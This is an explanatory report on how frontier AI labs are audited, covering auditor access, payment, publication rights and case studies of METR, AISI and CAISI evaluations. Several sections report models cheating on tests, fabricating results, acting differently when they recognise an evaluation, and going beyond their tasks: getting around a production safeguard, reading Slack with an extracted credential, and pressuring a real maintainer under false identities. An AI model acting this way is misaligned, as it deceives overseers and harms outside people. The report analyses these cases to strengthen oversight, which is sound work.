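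In an audit of conduct, the auditor checks what the company actually does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. METR came close to such an audit in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up unauthorised operations of their own. METR could not have determined this by testing the models alone, because the answer also depends on each company's monitoring and security.

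A developer that wants to find faults quickly should start with an audit of its safeguards. If it wants the public to believe its account of an incident or a pause, it needs an audit of its conduct, because the other kinds of audit don't test that account.

### How deep the access goes

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard argument against relying on a model's outputs alone. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further). The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

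An auditor needs more than a model's outputs, because tests of outputs alone can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one in 100,000 requests of a certain type. An auditor who sends 10,000 such requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure ((1 − 0.00001)^10,000). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need to send about 300,000 requests, which a popular product might receive in a day. White-box access lets the auditor use the model's internals to search for inputs that cause the failure, instead of relying on chance. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the model has but normally refuses to use. Training records may show that the developer's grader rewarded the behaviour, which would suggest that it will appear elsewhere.

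Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would itself benefit from deeper access, but its argument does not depend on that.

A developer can give an auditor more access than customers get without handing over the model's parameters, which someone might steal. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with safeguards removed) and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR reached all of this through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

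Security is the main argument against giving auditors deeper access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR (2026) conducts security tests and audits at least once a year, and developers should want the same from any auditor. Models can also go beyond the intended boundaries of a test, and OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found its models doing so. To measure a model's full ability, auditors sometimes need a version with lowered safeguards, so the agreement should name who is responsible for containing it and who can stop the test.

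Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
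| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

If this scale is right, no auditor can currently rule out that a determined developer is hiding something important. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo, and would gain from more auditing, which makes their admission about its limits more credible.

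### Who selects and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. This lets a developer pick people with the right skills, and it will probably show more to people it trusts. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy, makes this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, saying evaluators know that they give something up in return for privileged access.

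METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer that pays no fees can still apply pressure by withdrawing access. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this influence in their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They said that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their findings.

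The best evidence on auditor incentives comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned 240 plants to a control group, which carried on as before. For the other 233 plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent staff repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

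Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

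The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors distort their reports when the audited company hires and pays them, and that better terms can largely correct this. But the size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. A second team can check a smokestack reading by measuring it again, whereas two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign at random, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. The plants had a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly, because a regulator could punish them. And because the researchers changed several terms together, we can't tell from the experiment how much METR gains by refusing fees while developers still choose whether to invite it.

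Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator from a list of qualified ones. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

### How much time the auditor gets

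METR spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It caught the model cheating in about 1–2% of test attempts, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*. A few weeks can be enough to answer a narrow question, and a short audit is easier to fit in before a release.

An investigation is harder to schedule because nobody knows beforehand what it will find. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement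 they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An agreement should therefore count the auditor's time from the day the data are complete, and allow an extension if something unexpected appears.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date, and Brundage and colleagues point out that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions no longer hold. The main argument for keeping evaluators inside a company permanently is that they can reassess the system after a major change without negotiating a new contract.

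### Who may publish

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. After the three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). Under such terms, readers can't tell whether a report is short because of few findings or heavy redaction.

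Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak and that embedded staff might take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said that the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

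A week later Anthropic announced its terms. It was developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can dispute them in public | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

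SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic also has an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, for model evaluations and adversarial testing. In September it named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited rights.

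Anthropic defends its approval rights over newcomers by saying that they are still learning how its models operate and that the two sides need to build a working relationship. It is reasonable to limit what a new evaluator can see until it has proved that it can keep secrets. Controlling what it can publish is harder to justify, because Anthropic could protect those secrets with the redactions it already uses in tier 2. The prospect of promotion makes this control more of a problem, because a newcomer that wants better access has to please the company it is judging.

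METR's terms are much stronger. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The rest of METR, including researchers on other Anthropic projects, cannot see the team's material.

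METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture is the most likely to hinder an audit. A new design that let a model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read would be both a trade secret and a safety finding. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval, so the company still decides what METR sees.

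Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the level of risk, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Readers then know that something is missing and that the auditor objected. The risk of embarrassment is probably enough to discourage most bad redactions.

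METR published its own conditions on 14 October, the day before the announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet the openness condition, and METR says its report will describe the scope and limits of its work. Timing deserves equal attention in any contract, because a developer that can't veto a report may still delay it until it has replaced the model.

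Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Six evaluators reading everything an employee could read would spend most of their time keeping up. He is right about coverage, and a clean report from METR should not reassure anyone about areas it didn't examine. But six people can investigate a few important claims well. If METR chooses those claims itself and doesn't reveal its choices in advance, Anthropic has to keep all its records in order.

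### What other developers have arranged

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of the agreements at length.

| Evaluator | Subject | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
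| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, with a separate review of monitoring still under discussion | One run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended in 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

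These are serious assessments of important questions, and OpenAI is providing source code, training data and unfinished models for some of them. But the assessors still see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

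Apollo's publication terms are more balanced. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if it has a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to make the statement, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but an employee's warning may never reach the public unless documents support it.

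Employees may still hesitate to give such warnings. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi expects them to make others more cautious. A developer can deal with this by stating in the audit agreement what staff may tell the auditor and promising not to punish them for it.

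Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than an audit. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining counts in Goodfire's favour, but readers of its reports should know about the offer.

Google and Meta both took part in METR's assessment in early 2026, which METR says involved more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise late in the year. xAI has given METR access to its models. All three companies have signed the White House accord, pledging to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but none is known to have hosted an embedded team like METR's at Anthropic.

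### Whether a bad finding can stop anything

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator can halt a training run or block a release. Their evaluators can tell the company what is wrong, and in most cases tell the public something about it, but the company decides what to do.

There is a case for letting evaluators publish their findings but not veto a release. A veto would give a few outsiders control over decisions worth billions of dollars, and they might face more pressure to stay quiet. A developer choosing its own auditor would also have more reason to pick a lenient one. But publication is a weak check on decisions that can't wait. If evaluators find a problem a week before a release and their report comes out a month later, customers will already be using the model.

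AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 others signed in September, asks companies to give evaluators prompt and unfiltered communication with their boards. Directors can then overrule an executive who wants to ignore a finding, even before anything becomes public. The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if evaluators' reports are unfavorable. A developer could go further and promise that when an evaluator reports a serious problem, it will hold the affected run or release until the board has answered in writing. The company would still make the final decision, but it could no longer ignore the report.

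### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release. Neither depends on fees from developers, and both can draw on their governments' knowledge of weapons and national security. OpenAI describes its voluntary agreements with both in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). By September 2025, CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year.

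In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that before releasing o3, it gave the American and British institutes early versions of the model and the final launch candidates. The American institute tested cyber and biological abilities, and the British institute's tests included cyber and chemical abilities. Testers can start work on early versions, then use the final candidates to check whether their results still hold for the model that customers will get.

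CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, shows what a government team can add. CAISI received early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws but at first believed attackers couldn't use them because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. In a shorter engagement, the team might have concluded that both flaws were harmless.

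That account comes from OpenAI, which shows a weakness of government testing as a way to inform the public. A government may have good reasons to keep details of a dangerous ability secret, and the public then learns only what the developer or the institute chooses to release. A developer can sensibly use a government institute for tests that need classified knowledge, and a nonprofit with a firm right to publish its findings for questions about the developer's own conduct.

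### A checklist for judging an audit's terms

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What does the audit cover? | The claim that the developer wants people to believe, including claims about internal use | A test of the model offered as proof that the company behaves well |
| Who chose the questions? | The auditor, who can add more as the work goes on | The developer, with no room for change |
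| What could the auditor see? | Model internals, training records and original logs where the question needs them | Outputs and the developer's summaries only |
| Whom could the auditor talk to? | Any relevant employee, in private and without fear of punishment | A list of people approved by the developer |
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | An outside body, or a donor with no stake in the result | The developer, which also has other business with the auditor |
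| When did the clock start? | When the data were complete, with an extension available | On a fixed date close to a release |
| Who controlled the text? | The auditor, subject to redactions in categories agreed beforehand | The developer, through approval of the report |
| Can readers tell what is missing? | The auditor can disclose and dispute redactions | The auditor cannot mention them |
| Who had to respond? | The board, in writing, before the work went ahead | Nobody |
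| When does the finding expire? | The report names the changes that would invalidate it | The developer goes on citing it for later models |

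## How to judge what an audit has shown

An audit can have excellent terms and still establish very little. To judge one, a reader needs to know what the auditor examined, what it found, what changed as a result, and what it could not see. The published report usually covers the first two, but finding out the rest often requires looking at what the developer did next.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

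METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is an attempt to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models do much of the work on their successors, extreme abilities could appear suddenly, before the company has safeguards ready.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and internal staff surveys.

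The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including new unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
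| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The second row matters as much as the first, because a confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method, while estimates from different methods range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

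Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the new unreleased models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Data that only an insider or an auditor could see made it much harder to argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

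All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models, which included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is closer to these tasks than to fixing code, so a doubling on AECI need not mean that Anthropic's research overall has doubled in speed.

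### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and called that figure substantially uncertain. The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The result is also about 1.7 if the causes multiply instead of adding (1.9 to the power 0.8).

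That calculation explains why METR's headline does not contradict Anthropic's statements. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and thezvi reports that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A company can improve its models twice as fast without AI causing the full doubling. But METR's range includes a larger effect. If the true pace were three times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.6 times the old one.

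Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed in confidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it made Anthropic seem more certain than it was that the figure was below two, and an outsider could discover this only by reading both versions.

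METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had less evidence about how AI helps. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions by itself. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain does not translate directly into the same gain for the company.

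That second gap can be large. Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. Staff could be right that AI makes some of their work 12 times faster even though the company moves less than twice as fast.

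### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR states that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and readers cannot examine the evidence themselves.

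Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his defence in full. The argument is serious because a safety audit that speeds up rivals could add to the danger it describes. But METR need not be the only outsider to see the evidence. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report, which runs to about 100 pages, and publish only whether it agrees. thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

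The October terms for METR's embedded team allow a narrower range of redactions, limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The November report did not break those terms, since McCandlish says the work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. But estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts do not obviously fall into any of the October categories. If the embedded team's first report includes that sort of evidence, the new terms will have made a difference.

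METR's earlier work with Anthropic gave the public more to check. In October 2025, METR reviewed the company's first sabotage risk report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic showed METR drafts both with and without redactions. In its exercise with four developers in early 2026, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. By November, METR had seen more than in any earlier assessment, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

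Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped outsiders judge later claims that Anthropic was shifting resources towards safety. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest too. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

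The assessment's most direct challenge to Anthropic is in a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. In response, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its framework, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining 25 days after METR published, but it is unclear whether the audit contributed to that decision.

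### Faults found and fixed

A pre-release audit is most valuable when it finds a fault that the developer then repairs. Clear public examples are scarce, partly because developers have little reason to describe flaws that never reached customers. The American government's test of ChatGPT Agent found a serious combined attack, but on a version that OpenAI had already released. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its internal monitoring when they reported. A reader should count a fault as fixed only when someone other than the developer has repeated the attack and found that it no longer works.

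METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a better-documented case of an audit leading to a change, though the change was to a document. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It criticised the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes into account the changes that Anthropic was expected to make.

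That last objection gained support six months later, when METR found what looked like a large acceleration while people still directed the research. An auditor can be useful by questioning a developer's reasoning, even without a new test result, because the developer may reuse a bad argument about today's model when making the case for the next one.

### GPT-6 Astra: a finding without a visible consequence

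OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation in which Astra attacked simulated software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on, so one success can reach many victims. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

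The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber misuse classifiers switched off. The result therefore shows what the model itself tends to do, and it overstates the danger to the public if those classifiers would have stopped the attack. The result still matters to anyone who relies on the model to stay within its instructions, because a classifier can miss an attack, and OpenAI's own researchers may use the model under different safeguards.

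By contrast, OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks produced fewer serious flags for Astra (34) than for Sol (73), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. In flagged cases, Astra used an extracted credential to read Slack messages, altered a script to get around a production safeguard, and created users directly in a database.

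Both results can be right. A model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse on a difficult cyber task where attacking somebody else looks like the quickest way to succeed. An average over thousands of routine tasks will hide the second pattern. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let Astra answer emails, while AISI's is more relevant to someone about to give it credentials and a hard security problem.

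AISI's concerns emerged before the 28th, since Socket was already discussing the institute's work in early September. There is no public sign that the full report led OpenAI to withdraw or alter Astra. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also became public on the 28th and involved a similar worry about models exceeding their authority. But that was a different model, and the known reason for shelving it is OpenAI's internal tests. Astra's release does not prove that OpenAI ignored the audit, because the company had added safeguards and restricted the model's advanced cyber functions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the audit's finding changed any of those measures.

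### GPT-5.6 Sol: a result that depends on the scoring

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a loophole or breaking a task's rules instead of doing the work. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but the estimate changed greatly under other scoring rules. Tabbit (2026) records the three estimates.

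| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

The estimate is the task length at which a curve relating length to the chance of success falls to half. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that most of METR's tasks take a person between a few minutes and a day. If cheating counts as success, the curve stays above half for even the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on extending it far beyond the data. Leaving out the cheating removes attempts on some of the most informative tasks. The remaining data hardly constrain the estimate, and its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

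Averaging the three figures will not help, because they measure different things. The lowest is the best guide to how much honest work a customer can get from the model. The figure that counts cheating as success is closer to a measure of how often the model can get a grader to accept its answer, which is useful to know if another AI system will check its work. Neither figure shows what the model could do if it tried to complete every task properly.

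The evidence that Sol cheated is much stronger than the evidence for any of the time horizons. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card also acknowledges cases of Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. A developer deciding on a release should treat the cheating as the audit's main finding. Quoting only the 11.3-hour time horizon would suggest a moderate improvement in a well-understood measure, but METR had learned that the measure no longer worked on this model.

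### How audits miss things

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, the measured rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The effect on an audit depends on how many of the tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the auditor will see misbehaviour in 8% of them, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes. If it recognises 95% of them, the auditor will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% and may call the model safe.

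Tests of extreme behaviour are often the least realistic, so models could be most likely to recognise that they are being tested where this does the most harm. Testers also count only the cases they can detect, for instance from the model's written reasoning. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing the test results with records of real internal use.

A model may fail a test it has the ability to pass because it refuses the task, lacks a tool it would normally have, or runs out of time. OpenAI helped METR with two of these problems by providing the "railfree" version of Sol and a guide to its agent software. Computing power is harder for outsiders to match. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that developers run their models with vastly more of it than the public can. An auditor should therefore state its computing budget and show whether results were still improving when that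 budget ran out.

Pass rates need similar care. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Even if the rate is 20%, an attacker who can try ten times independently has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). Describing the result as an 80% failure rate would therefore be misleading about a persistent attacker, even though it is accurate for a single attempt. On expert-level tasks in the same evaluation, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap too small to matter much in a decision about either model.

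Short testing periods leave auditors too little time to discover their own mistakes. METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the work had ended after three weeks, METR might have published a view it later abandoned. A clean result from a short audit deserves particular caution when the question is complicated, because the auditor may have run out of time before finding the problem.

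The tested version can also differ from the one people use. Most obviously, an audit of an early version can miss abilities that later training adds. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving METR the final version of Sol. AISI tested Astra without classifiers, so the results apply to the model but not to the complete product.

A conclusion about one set of models can quickly go out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report addresses the situation on 15 July but appeared 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two more unreleased models. The finding that catastrophic risk was low in July may be sound, but citing it as evidence about the models Anthropic had in November would be a mistake.

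### Tests that reached real systems

Audits can cause incidents. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack to solve its challenge. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) adds that agents created false identities to put pressure on the maintainer, and that the unexpected behaviour involved both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

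The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. AISI does not know how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, and nobody can tell from its actions alone. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test, the reverse of evaluation awareness, may do things to real people that it would otherwise avoid.

This incident, like the Hugging Face break-in and Irregular's test of Meta's Muse, weakens the assumption that testing a dangerous model is always safer than releasing it. A test gives the model a difficult objective, often with reduced safeguards and sometimes with an internet connection the task does not need.

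AISI worked with GitHub to clean up after its agent and notify affected users, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or stop actions outside the permitted scope. It is reviewing how it designs evaluations so that containment will not depend on the model's behaviour. In September it studied Astra's supply-chain attacks entirely in simulation. Simulation protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that the situation is artificial, so auditors may have to give up some realism for safety.

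### Measuring the harm that audits avoid

No study has yet measured how much harm audits of frontier models prevent. Researchers would need to know what would have happened without the audit, and developers do not release pairs of comparable models with only one audited. Developers choose which models outsiders examine, and tend to choose the most capable ones, which are also the most likely to cause harm. Those models also receive stronger misuse classifiers and closer monitoring, so a good record after release might be due entirely to these safeguards.

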